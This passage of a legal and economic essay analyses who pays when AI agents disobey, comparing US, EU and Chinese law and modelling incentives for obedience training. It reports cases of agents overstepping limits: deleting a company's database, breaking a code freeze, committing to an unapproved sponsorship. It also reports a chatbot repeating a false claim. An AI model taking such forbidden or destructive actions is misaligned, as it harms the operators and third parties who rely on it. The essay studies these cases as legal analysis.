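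An operator would have to rule out an ambiguous instruction and hidden commands from an attacker as causes of the disobedience, and a complete log could help. It would also have to show that agents do not ordinarily disobey unless they are defective. A supplier would dispute that claim on the same grounds as in a negligence case.

### Two views on strict liability

Ryan Calo expects courts to be reluctant to hold makers of useful AI strictly liable, so he thinks claimants would instead have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Carelessness is hard to prove while there are few accepted safety practices. But Calo told Axios that negligence law could still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm sues AI companies, is more optimistic and argues that existing consumer-protection and product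 liability law can address much of the problem.

Yao goes further than Clarkson. When an agent abandons its user's goal for one the user never approved, Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect. Yao compares this to employment law, where an employer is not liable for what an employee does after leaving work to pursue private business.

Yao's rule would cover fewer cases of disobedience than it first appears to. It distinguishes an agent that uses a forbidden method to pursue its assigned goal from one that adopts a new goal. The PocketOS agent was apparently trying to fix a login problem, so Yao's test would probably classify the deletion as an unauthorised method. Liability would then depend on who controlled the agent's methods and whether the agent should have asked first, which is close to an ordinary negligence inquiry.

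One of Yao's examples also shows how poorly product liability covers such losses. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and Heyneman ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao suggests that the developer might be liable for letting the agent make the commitment without a spending cap or confirmation. But Heyneman lost only money, so the economic loss rule would be a serious obstacle to a product liability claim.

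Calo's prediction seems safer for now. In many states, even a "strict" design-defect claim requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, so the two approaches would often give the same result.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would remove several of these obstacles. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It classifies AI systems as products and counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, so it would let some claimants recover losses that the economic loss rule now excludes.

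The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. They would also be strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition, even to people they had no contract with. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would find it hard to argue that disobedience was not part of the design. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, so a developer would struggle to defend a $2,400 cap on a $300,000 loss.

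The bill's benefit to businesses is less clear. One section is headed "Developer liability for harm to business or consumer", and the bill's definition of a person includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals, and state and federal attorneys general. PocketOS might therefore have no claim of its own unless Congress changed the wording.

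An operator would be better protected as a defendant. If it used the agent as the developer intended, it would generally not be liable for that use alone, and a court would have to dismiss it from the case if the developer was also sued and could pay. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, whenever the harm occurred, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

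According to PolicyRisk, the bill gained cosponsors in March 2026. It is not known to have left the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so a new version would need another lead sponsor.

### State bills

In 2025, lawmakers in all 50 states introduced AI bills, and 38 states enacted about 100 measures, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Few of these laws specify who pays for an agent's mistakes. One exception is a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, though it removes a defence without creating a new claim.

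A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closer to covering disobedience. It would have made developers liable to people other than the user when an AI did something that would be a tort if a human did it, if the user had neither intended nor foreseen the act. Developers would have been liable even if they had taken care. The bill did not pass that year.

An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026 would instead have shielded developers that published safety reports from liability for disasters, unless the developer caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. It covered only events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so it would not have affected a claim like PocketOS's. The bill was not known to have become law by early December 2026.

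### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress can override state law, a power lawyers call pre-emption. Because product liability is mostly state law, a broadly worded federal act could remove a victim's claim without replacing it. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on states regulating AI. A Senate Commerce Committee memo warned that, under Supreme Court decisions, "regulating" includes court-made law and product liability claims. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

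Later proposals are narrower. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would override some state AI rules but allow general state law to apply, and create a federal duty of care for developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A House draft from June, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. Ordinary product liability law does not target AI, so it would probably have survived. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy is specifically about AI, so a developer might have argued that the draft would bar it. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of their draft in July as the FRONTIER Act.

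In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The overridden categories don't include claims for damages, so an operator could probably still sue over a database its agent deleted. But the operator might lose useful evidence if developers no longer had to report incidents to states, unless federal law required similar reports. In some states it might also lose the argument that a developer's violation of a state safety law proves negligence.

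Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could limit the orders a court could issue in a case like California's lawsuit against OpenAI, but not the damages it could award. After safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

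The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. That policy depends on courts accepting victims' claims, and experts have warned that existing US law may not cover rogue agents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. In October, Trahan released a separate draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing further bills on company liability for the Congress that begins in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them.

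## How Chinese law places the loss

In China, someone who loses data or money because an agent disobeyed must usually prove that a person or company was careless. The Hangzhou Internet Court took this approach in December 2025, in China's first ruling on false information from a chatbot, and the Supreme People's Court made it the general rule for AI cases in September 2026. Operators are in a stronger position under their contracts, because Chinese law lets businesses as well as consumers challenge a supplier's liability cap. As of early December 2026, there was no known Chinese ruling on a loss caused by a disobedient agent.

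### The campus that did not exist

According to Huanqiu's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元*, the elder brother of a student who had taken the national entrance exam asked a chatbot about applying to a university on 29 June 2025. The chatbot described a campus that the university does not have. When he objected, it repeated the claim, offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after he gave it the university's admissions information.

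The man sued for 9,999 yuan. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account of the case. He argued that the chatbot had promised compensation, and that he had lost the chance to apply and spent money checking the facts because of its false information. The court rejected the whole claim, and neither side appealed.

The court announced on 29 December 2025 that its judgment had taken effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so the January 2026 date given by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG must be wrong. The court had not published the judgment itself by February 2026, and what lawyers know of its reasoning comes from the court's summary and the press.

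The court held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company that had developed the chatbot. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make a legally binding promise, so an AI can neither make one itself nor act as a company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot as a tool for stating its own intentions, and had never indicated that it would stand by whatever the chatbot wrote. The court also did not think that social convention or business practice yet made it reasonable to rely on such an offer.

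Under the Civil Code, the producer of a defective product is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for the harm the product causes however careful it was. The court instead classified the chatbot as a service, following the wording of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, so the developer was liable only if it was at fault. The court reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. It added that information is not normally highly dangerous and that a developer cannot foresee or control every answer. It also feared that strict liability would hold back the AI industry.

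Finally, the court found that the developer had taken reasonable care. Providers must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use standard industry methods to improve accuracy. This developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. Its chatbot also used retrieval-augmented generation, looking up source material before answering. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained that a provider is automatically at fault if its system produces illegal content, but only has to make a reasonable effort to ensure that answers are accurate.

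The man would have lost the case even if the developer had been careless, because he produced no evidence of loss and the court found that the false information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply.

### Whether the reasoning fits an agent

Several of the court's reasons for treating the chatbot as a service are weaker when an agent deletes or buys something.

An agent sold to manage bookings has a specific purpose, and an inspector could test one aspect of its quality fairly easily by telling it 10,000 times not to delete anything and counting the deletions. A supplier cannot predict everything its agent will do, but it can decide which actions need a person's approval. The 2023 rules that the court relied on cover services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for the public, and deleting a storage volume does not fit that description well.

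The court's remark about danger is of limited help to a claimant. The Civil Code's rules on highly dangerous activities concern things such as nuclear plants, aircraft and explosives, and a coding agent would hardly qualify. The worry about holding back the industry applies to agents as much as to chatbots. Commenting on the case, the head of the court's cross-border trade division also argued that product liability is unsuitable because each output of a generative system is unique and cannot be fully reproduced. A supplier could make the same argument about an agent's actions.

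If a court treated an agent as a service, the operator could still use the ruling to argue that the supplier took too little care. According to CTILS, the court expected a provider's reliability to reach the average market level. If most coding agents ask before they delete live data, a supplier whose agent does not ask may fall below that level. The court also wanted providers to give specific, timely warnings when a professional question involves someone's safety or property. By analogy, a notice on the welcome page might not be enough when an agent is about to delete a company's records. Ivy Liang expects Chinese courts to demand more of providers that have more control over the system and make more money from it. She cites a copyright dispute in which courts held an AI platform liable because it had let users train models on images of the superhero Ultraman.

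Third parties could have a stronger claim than users. The Hangzhou developer's warnings counted as reasonable care because they stopped users from trusting the chatbot too much. That reason does not apply to a stranger whose server an agent breaks into.

### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that liability for harm caused by AI now depends on ordinary fault unless a law provides otherwise. In judging fault, courts should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it carries, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control it. Liability falls on the people and companies that develop, provide or use the AI, not on the AI itself.

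An agent's autonomy could help either side. An operator would argue that a supplier whose agent is allowed to run unsupervised for hours should build in more safeguards. The supplier would reply that the more independently an agent works, the less anyone can foresee what it will do. The guidance does not seem to settle the point. It also leaves open whether an agent is a product, since product liability is one of the laws that "provide otherwise".

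The guidance is a policy document, which ranks below a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, though Zhao considers its practical authority significant. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship* (2026), the court tends to draft formal interpretations slowly because it wants them to last. The guidance's drafters consulted lower courts, government bodies, industry and selected experts, but not the general public.

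Much of the document concerns content, such as fake videos of real people. According to *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026), a provider can avoid paying damages if it promptly removes infringing content after a complaint. A court official justified this by saying that providers cannot review every result. The rule makes sense for a video that stays online for weeks, but it is little use to a firm like PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds.

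Users who deliberately prompt an AI to produce harmful content can also be liable, as Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reported. An operator whose agent broke a rule had told the agent not to do what it did, so this provision should not make the operator liable.

The provisions on cars are a closer guide to agents, because a car's software also acts on the world. If a car defect and a driver's mistake both contribute to an accident, the victim can sue both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Manufacturers can also be liable to consumers for misleading claims about how much a car can do by itself, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*. An operator might use the same reasoning against a supplier whose advertised read-only mode did not work. But a car is plainly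 a product, so these provisions do not show how a court would classify an agent.

In the spring of 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a developer to stop developing and operating an agent that interacted with other companies' platforms, according to MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026). The court issued the order before a final judgment in an unfair competition dispute. The case did not concern an operator's loss, so it gives no guidance on damages.

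### Challenging the liability cap

A Chinese operator that sues its supplier for breach of contract generally does not have to prove carelessness. Article 577 of the Civil Code makes a party liable if it does not perform as agreed, though some types of contract have their own rules. Damages under Article 584 include lost profit, up to what the supplier could have foreseen when it made the contract. The operator must still show that the supplier broke a promise, which is as hard as in other countries if the contract has no term about obeying instructions.

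The Civil Code gives the operator several ways to attack a cap in standard terms.

| Article | Rule | Effect on a cap of 12 months' fees |
|---|---|---|
| 496 | The supplier must take reasonable steps to point out terms that limit its liability, and explain them if asked | The customer can have the cap left out of the contract if it never noticed or understood it |
| 497 | A standard term is void if it unreasonably reduces the supplier's liability or excludes the customer's main rights | A court can strike out the cap as unreasonable |
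| 498 | If a standard term has two reasonable meanings, the court adopts the one less favourable to the supplier | An unclear exclusion may not cover acts that the operator had forbidden |
| 506 | No term can excuse injury to a person, or property loss caused intentionally or by gross negligence | The cap fails if the supplier was grossly negligent |

These rules protect businesses as well as consumers. The Supreme People's Court strengthened Article 496 in a 2023 interpretation. Under that interpretation, a supplier that contracts online cannot prove that it pointed out a term merely by showing that the customer ticked a box or saw a pop-up window. A supplier might therefore lose a liability cap that it put in the middle of a long document, and would be safer displaying the cap in bold type on a separate page.

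Suppose a Chinese supplier copied the $2,400 cap in the American business contracts, and a customer lost $300,000. If the supplier had known for months that its deletion block did not work and kept selling the agent, a court could find gross negligence and ignore the cap. If the supplier had made an ordinary mistake, the customer would have to persuade the court that capping damages at 0.8% of the loss was unreasonable. Even then, the court would reduce the damages under Articles 591 and 592 if the customer had failed to limit its loss or had contributed to it, for example by keeping no backups.

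Two Chinese companies cannot avoid these rules by choosing Californian law for a purely domestic contract, because Chinese law lets parties choose foreign law only when the contract has a foreign element. A Chinese company that buys from a foreign supplier could lose the protection, much as a German company could.

### Claims outside the contract

Article 1165 of the Civil Code makes anyone who carelessly infringes another person's "civil rights and interests" liable for the damage. The phrase is broad, and the Code has no general bar on claims for pure economic loss. The Hangzhou court treated the man's claim as one for pure economic loss. It said such a loss does not by itself show that the defendant acted unlawfully, so the court must ask whether the defendant broke a duty of care.

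A rental firm that lost a Saturday's income in an outage like the one at PocketOS could therefore try to sue the model developer in China, whereas California's rule on purely financial loss would probably block the same claim at the start. The firm would still have to show the Chinese court what the developer should have done differently, and a court worried about burdening the industry may be reluctant to find that a developer owed a duty to its customers' customers.

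It is also unclear in China whether deleted data counts as property. Article 127 of the Civil Code leaves any protection of data and virtual property to other laws. A claimant with strong evidence of carelessness may not need to settle the question, because data can be an "interest" even if it isn't property.

The supplier will hold most of the evidence. A Chinese court can order a party to produce documents that the party controls, including electronic records. If the party refuses without good reason, the court can accept the other side's account of what the documents contain. The September guidance mentions training data, training records and the model's operation as evidence a developer may have to produce, but only in copyright cases.

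If two careless companies separately contribute to the same loss, Article 1172 divides liability between them by responsibility, or equally if a court cannot tell who was more to blame. A cloud provider that lost $300,000 might therefore have to collect $150,000 each from the agent provider and the model developer. In California, it could collect the full $300,000 from either.

A claimant that persuaded a court to treat the agent as a product could claim from the producer or the seller under Articles 1202 and 1203 without proving carelessness. It would still have to prove a defect, which the Product Quality Law defines as an unreasonable danger to people or property, or a failure to meet a national or industry safety standard. Companies can bring such claims in China, but not under the EU's new directive. The producer would not be liable if scientific knowledge when it released the product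 could not have revealed the defect.

Article 1206 adds a duty well suited to AI agents: a producer or seller that discovers a defect after release must stop selling the product, warn customers or recall it, and must pay for any additional harm caused by delay. A supplier that learned of a fault in its agent's confirmation step and did nothing for three months would have little defence. Punitive damages are available only if somebody dies or suffers serious harm to their health.

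### A purchase the operator had forbidden

The Hangzhou ruling is of little help to an operator whose agent bought something against orders. The court refused to enforce the chatbot's offer partly because the company had not used the model to state its intentions, whereas an operator that connects an agent to a shopping account has used the agent for that purpose. China's E-Commerce Law also provides that a contract made through an automated system binds whoever uses the system.

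The operator might do better under Article 147 of the Civil Code, which lets a party ask a court to cancel a contract it made under a serious misunderstanding, for example about the price or quantity. Unlike the rule Singapore's judges applied to the cryptocurrency trades, Article 147 does not require the seller to have known of the mistake. The party must apply within 90 days of discovering the mistake and may have to compensate the seller.

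In 2022 the Supreme People's Court extended this rule to cases in which a third party conveys someone's wishes incorrectly. An operator that set a $200 limit could argue that its agent did this when it ordered a $2,000 chair. But the Hangzhou court said an AI cannot be a messenger. A court that followed that statement strictly might treat the order as the operator's own, placed with a tool the operator chose, and find no misunderstanding.

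Chinese law lets consumers return most goods bought online within seven days of receiving them without giving a reason, though they usually pay the return postage. A company has no such right, so it would probably have to resell the $2,000 chair at a $600 loss.

The E-Commerce Law makes payment companies bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they can prove that the user's fault caused the payment. A user who gave the agent a payment password would find it hard to deny fault.

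### The 2026 guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, China's first national policy on agents. The Cyberspace Administration said in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that agents' autonomy and high level of access had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

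The sixth item deals with disobedience. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users should keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it, and agents should not go beyond what the user has authorised. Lemkin's code freeze would be a simple example of a limit on authorisation, and the Replit agent would have exceeded it. The seventh item calls for built-in rules and guardrails, and for records that let people trace what an agent did.

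The strictness of supervision depends on how an agent is used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the document relies mainly on companies' own assessments, reports, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A coding agent at a small software firm would probably receive the lighter supervision, even though it can destroy a business's only database.

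The document encourages suppliers to write fair user agreements that define each side's rights and duties, but it does not say what a fair division would be. It also proposes voluntary credit ratings in which hiding information about defects would count against a company.

China's guidelines on AI agents are best read as government policy that regulators may later turn into binding rules. The official announcement, in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), describes them as guidelines and gives no effective date. Most of the items are instructions to officials and industry to study, develop, explore or encourage something, and none sets a penalty. Some accounts give the impression that the guidelines have been binding since July 2026. Zhao's *China's new AI rules*, for instance, groups them with two other developments and calls July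 "an important milestone". This may be because a separate set of measures, on AI services that imitate human personalities, did come into force in July, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

It therefore gives a victim no right to sue. It could still help a victim prove carelessness, because the Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider what a company did to prevent harm. A supplier whose agent can easily exceed its user's authorisation would have to explain why it had ignored a risk that the government had described. The document also supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. If a court classified such an agent as a product, breaking one of those safety standards could prove a defect.

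According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts believe that people can control agents with firm limits on computing power, spending and access. A supplier could cite that view to argue that the operator should have set such limits itself.

China still has no general AI law. In July 2026 the government's main planning agency called for faster work on one, but any rules on compensation for agents' mistakes have yet to be written.

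### The same four losses in the EU, the US and China

| Loss | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator's business data and downtime | No claim under the new product rules. Contract claims depend on national law, and German courts can strike out a low cap | Contract claim, usually capped at about a year's fees unless the supplier was grossly negligent | Contract claim, usually without proof of carelessness. A court can strike out an unreasonable cap |
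| A consumer's private data | Product liability claim with no cap, but often little money for sentimental loss | Contract claim with a low cap. Courts disagree about whether data is property | Contract claim, or a tort claim with proof of carelessness |
| Harm to third parties | People can claim for damaged property and private data. Companies usually have to prove fault | Proof of carelessness or a defect, with little chance of recovering purely financial loss | Proof of carelessness. Purely financial loss is possible but uncertain |
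| An unwanted purchase | Usually binding, but consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases | Usually binding, and returns depend on the shop | Usually binding, but consumers have seven days to return most goods |

Leaked personal information is an exception to China's general fault rule. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that harms someone by infringing their rights in personal data it handles has to prove that it was not at fault. The people whose files became public in Alice's case would therefore have an easier claim than the cloud provider, which would have to prove that somebody else had been careless.

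A consumer who lost family photographs would have the clearest claim in Germany, under the new product liability rules, though the payment might not be the largest. A small company that lost its database would do better under Chinese or German law than under the law of most American states, because it would have a real chance of getting the liability cap removed. That advantage is still theoretical in China, where no court is known to have ruled on the question in a dispute over a disobedient agent.

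## Whether developers gain by making agents more obedient

A developer gains by making its agents more obedient only if it saves or earns more than the training costs. If its liability is capped at $2,400, the money it saves on payouts covers almost none of that cost, so the incentive must come from customers who will pay more for a safer agent or stop using a dangerous one. Higher liability would strengthen the incentive, but the developer might respond by adding approval prompts or removing functions, and operators who expected full compensation might stop keeping backups.

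### The economics of accidents

Economists judge accident law by the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them, so a precaution that costs $10 and prevents $5 of harm is a waste. The American judge Richard Posner (2005) writes in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that Calabresi, a founder of this approach, wanted the law to reduce that total by placing responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider".

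Sometimes the amount of damage is the same whoever is legally responsible for it. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher must pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. Either way, he keeps it only if it earns more than its other costs plus $3, so the liability rule affects which man ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

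This works only if bargaining costs nothing. In practice, as Coase pointed out, people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When that costs too much, the legal rule does affect how much harm occurs. An operator already has a contract with its supplier but can rarely change the standard terms, and no single operator would pay to retrain a model that a million others use. Strangers cannot bargain, because they don't know in advance whose agent will harm them.

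Where bargaining is difficult, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, would place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, they would place it on the party that can most easily persuade the cheapest avoider to act. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI agents. Users may be unable to recognise a defect or change how the agent works, which is a reason to make the provider pay. Providers object that they cannot quantify the risk because they don't know how customers will use their agents. In doubtful cases the provider still seems the better choice, since it can change a default setting for everyone or give a discount to customers who keep backups, while an operator has no similar influence over the provider.

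*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) summarises Steven Shavell's simplest model of how the main liability rules affect behaviour. A company spends *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident that causes harm *h*. The cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the company pays both parts, so its cheapest choice is also the cheapest for society. Under negligence the company pays for harm only if it took less care than the court required. If the court requires the amount of care that minimises the total cost, the company will meet that standard, because taking less care would cost it more.

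Strict liability and negligence differ in how much risky activity they encourage. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxi drivers who take due care but still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers pay nothing for those accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. A careful supplier of agents would likewise pay nothing for the harm its agents still did to strangers, so subscriptions would be too cheap and people would give agents too many risky tasks.

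### A model with a million operators

The figures in this example are invented. A developer supplies agents directly to a million operators, who each pay $200 a month. Every year one operator in a thousand loses $300,000 because its agent disobeyed, so the 1,000 losses total $300 million. Training the model to follow instructions more reliably would cost $50 million a year and cut the number of losses to 500. A larger programme would cost $100 million and cut it to 400.

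| Yearly spending on training | Operators' losses | Total cost to society | Developer's cost with full liability | Developer's cost with a $2,400 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million | $2.4 million |
| $50 million | $150 million | $200 million | $200 million | $51.2 million |
| $100 million | $120 million | $220 million | $220 million | $101 million |

The $50 million programme is best for society, and a developer that had to pay for every loss would choose it. The larger programme would cost another $50 million but prevent only another $30 million of losses, so even a fully liable developer would accept some disobedience.

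With the cap, the developer would not pay for the $50 million programme. The programme prevents $150 million of losses but reduces the developer's payments by only $1.2 million, leaving it $48.8 million worse off. Even that reduction assumes that every harmed operator collects the $2,400. Few would find it worth suing, so the developer would save less.

Customers may give the developer a better reason to invest. The training saves operators $150 million in losses, but they also lose $1.2 million in payouts, so their remaining gain is $148.8 million. Some share of that gain, *s*, may return to the developer through higher prices or through profit from customers who would otherwise have left. In millions of dollars, the developer comes out ahead if:

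1.2 + 148.8*s* > 50

*s* > 48.8 ÷ 148.8 ≈ 32.8%

The developer therefore invests only if it receives about a third of the operators' remaining gain. With no liability, it would need 33.3%. Its capped liability lowers that share by only about half a percentage point, so nearly all of its incentive comes from its customers.

A third of the gain is only $48.80 per operator, which the developer could recover by raising the monthly price by about $4, or 2%. It could instead keep its price and rely on the training to retain customers. If each subscription brings in $1,200 of profit a year, the training pays for itself by keeping about 41,000 customers, or 4% of the total, who would otherwise have left.

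The training prevents 500 losses, so the cap would have to be $100,000, about 42 times the annual subscription, for lower payouts alone to cover the training's cost. Tripling the cap to $7,200 would raise the developer's saving to only $3.6 million.

### Whether operators will pay for obedience

Operators should be glad to pay $4 a month more for training that saves each of them about $149 a year on average. If they knew how often each agent disobeyed, the cap would matter little. Shavell found that customers who know the risk of each seller's product compare sellers by price plus expected loss, so careful sellers win customers even if the law never makes a seller pay.

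Customers often know only the average risk. In another of Shavell's examples, diners know that restaurants sometimes cause food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that spent more on hygiene could not charge more for its meals, so restaurants would take too little care.

Operators have the same difficulty. In the model, an operator has a 99% chance of going ten years without a loss before the training and a 99.5% chance after it, so it could learn almost nothing about the training's effect from its own experience. Even a company with 100 subscriptions would expect one loss in ten years before the training and one in twenty years after it. Published tests could help only if they measured the kind of disobedience that causes real losses.

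Operators may also underestimate the risk. One that believed its yearly chance of a loss was one in 10,000 would value the training at about $15 a year, much less than the $48.80 the developer needs. It would probably also reject a better warranty, because it would value full cover at $30 a year at most, and that cover would cost the developer $150 per operator even after the training. News stories about deleted databases could instead lead operators to overestimate the risk and be willing to pay more than the training is worth.

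Companies that build agents on another company's model may understand the risk better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the firms money and they will pay more for it.

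The provider may still spend too little, since it receives only part of what the firms save. In the million-operator model, a developer would do the training if it received half of its customers' gain, but not if it received a quarter. Tsoy also finds that the results are similar if the provider is liable for accidents, much as Coase would have expected. But this result depends on firms knowing how much the provider's training reduces accidents. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

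The price operators will pay gives developers little reason to protect people outside the contract. If each incident in the million-operator model also cost strangers $100,000, the training would save them $50 million. Operators would pay extra to prevent those losses only if they expected the strangers to sue them.

### Backups and careless operators

Only operators control the permissions they grant and the backups they keep, and these safeguards can be cheaper than training. Suppose a tested backup in a separate account costs each operator $60 a year. It might prevent 90% of each loss if the main danger is a deleted database, but perhaps only half if the agent can also leak data or spend money. The table shows the total cost to society in both cases.

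| Precautions | If backups prevent 90% of each loss | If backups prevent half of each loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $300 million |
| Training only | $200 million | $200 million |
| Backups only | $90 million | $210 million |
| Training and backups | $125 million | $185 million |

In the first case, the training isn't worth buying once every operator has a backup, because it costs $50 million and prevents only another $15 million of losses. Operators are then the cheapest cost avoiders, and the suppliers' low caps look sensible. In the second case, the best choice is to have both the training and the backups. If every operator has a backup, the training is worth its cost only if more than $100,000 of each $300,000 loss remains despite the backup.

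Full compensation would weaken operators' incentive to take precautions. An operator that expected to recover its whole $300,000 loss would save nothing by paying $60 for a backup. Posner cites research suggesting that workers' compensation, which pays injured employees whether or not anyone was at fault, may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. The effect on operators would probably be smaller than the model implies, because a payment that arrives a year later does not bring back customers lost in the meantime.

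Courts can reduce this problem by cutting or refusing damages when the victim was careless, as German and Chinese law already allows. Shavell shows that both sides will take the right amount of care if courts set the right standard for each. Setting that standard would be fairly easy for backups, because a court only has to check whether the operator had a working one. It is harder for access tokens. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, and a court would have to decide whether a reasonable operator would have noticed that it could also delete a database.

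Shavell proved that, even with a perfect standard of care, no liability rule based only on the harm and each side's care can make both sides limit a risky activity to the right amount. For that, each side would have to bear all of the loss that remains when both are careful. If the developer pays for that loss, careful operators will use agents too much. If operators pay, a careful developer has too little reason to limit sales of risky agents to customers who underestimate the danger.

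### What courts can observe, and what lawsuits cost

A negligence rule encourages only the precautions that a court can check. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver looks in the mirror, which a court usually can't find out and so can't include in the required standard. A court can easily see whether an agent had a confirmation step, but it would struggle to judge how well the developer had trained the model to respect limits. The developer might therefore add the step and neglect the training, even if the training would prevent more harm. Under strict liability, the developer would choose whatever reduced losses most cheaply, because it would have to pay for them however careful the court thought it had been.

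*Operational Agency* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of what courts can observe. It treats a developer's safety reports, risk analyses and choice of training constraints as evidence of how much care the developer took. It compares a developer that ignores its own safety logs to tugboat owners who failed to use radios to hear weather warnings. Such records could prove that a developer knew its model ignored commands to stop, but they would be less useful for proving that a better training method existed. Developers that expected to hand them over in court might also write fewer of them.

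The best rule may therefore depend on the available evidence. Yao thinks fault-based liability works best when a court can reconstruct the interaction between the human and the AI, and that strict liability compensates victims better when that evidence is missing. American product liability law, however, is only partly strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts adopted strict liability for products partly because negligence was hard to prove, but that the law on design and warning defects has since moved back towards a negligence standard.

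An uncertain standard can make companies careless, but Shavell shows that it may also lead a company to take more care than necessary if the company fears that a court will underestimate its efforts. A developer with this fear would probably spend the extra money on precautions that a judge can see.

Strict liability can be expensive to administer, because victims have claims even when the developer has taken every worthwhile precaution. Shavell reports estimates that the American liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. In the million-operator model, a fully liable developer that paid $50 million for the training would still owe victims $150 million. At a dollar for each dollar paid, running the system would add another $150 million. The total would be $350 million, compared with $300 million with no liability and no training. On these figures, full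 liability is worthwhile only if administration costs less than about 67 cents for each dollar paid to victims. A supplier might stay below that by settling clear claims automatically, but probably not if each deletion led to a lawsuit over its cause.

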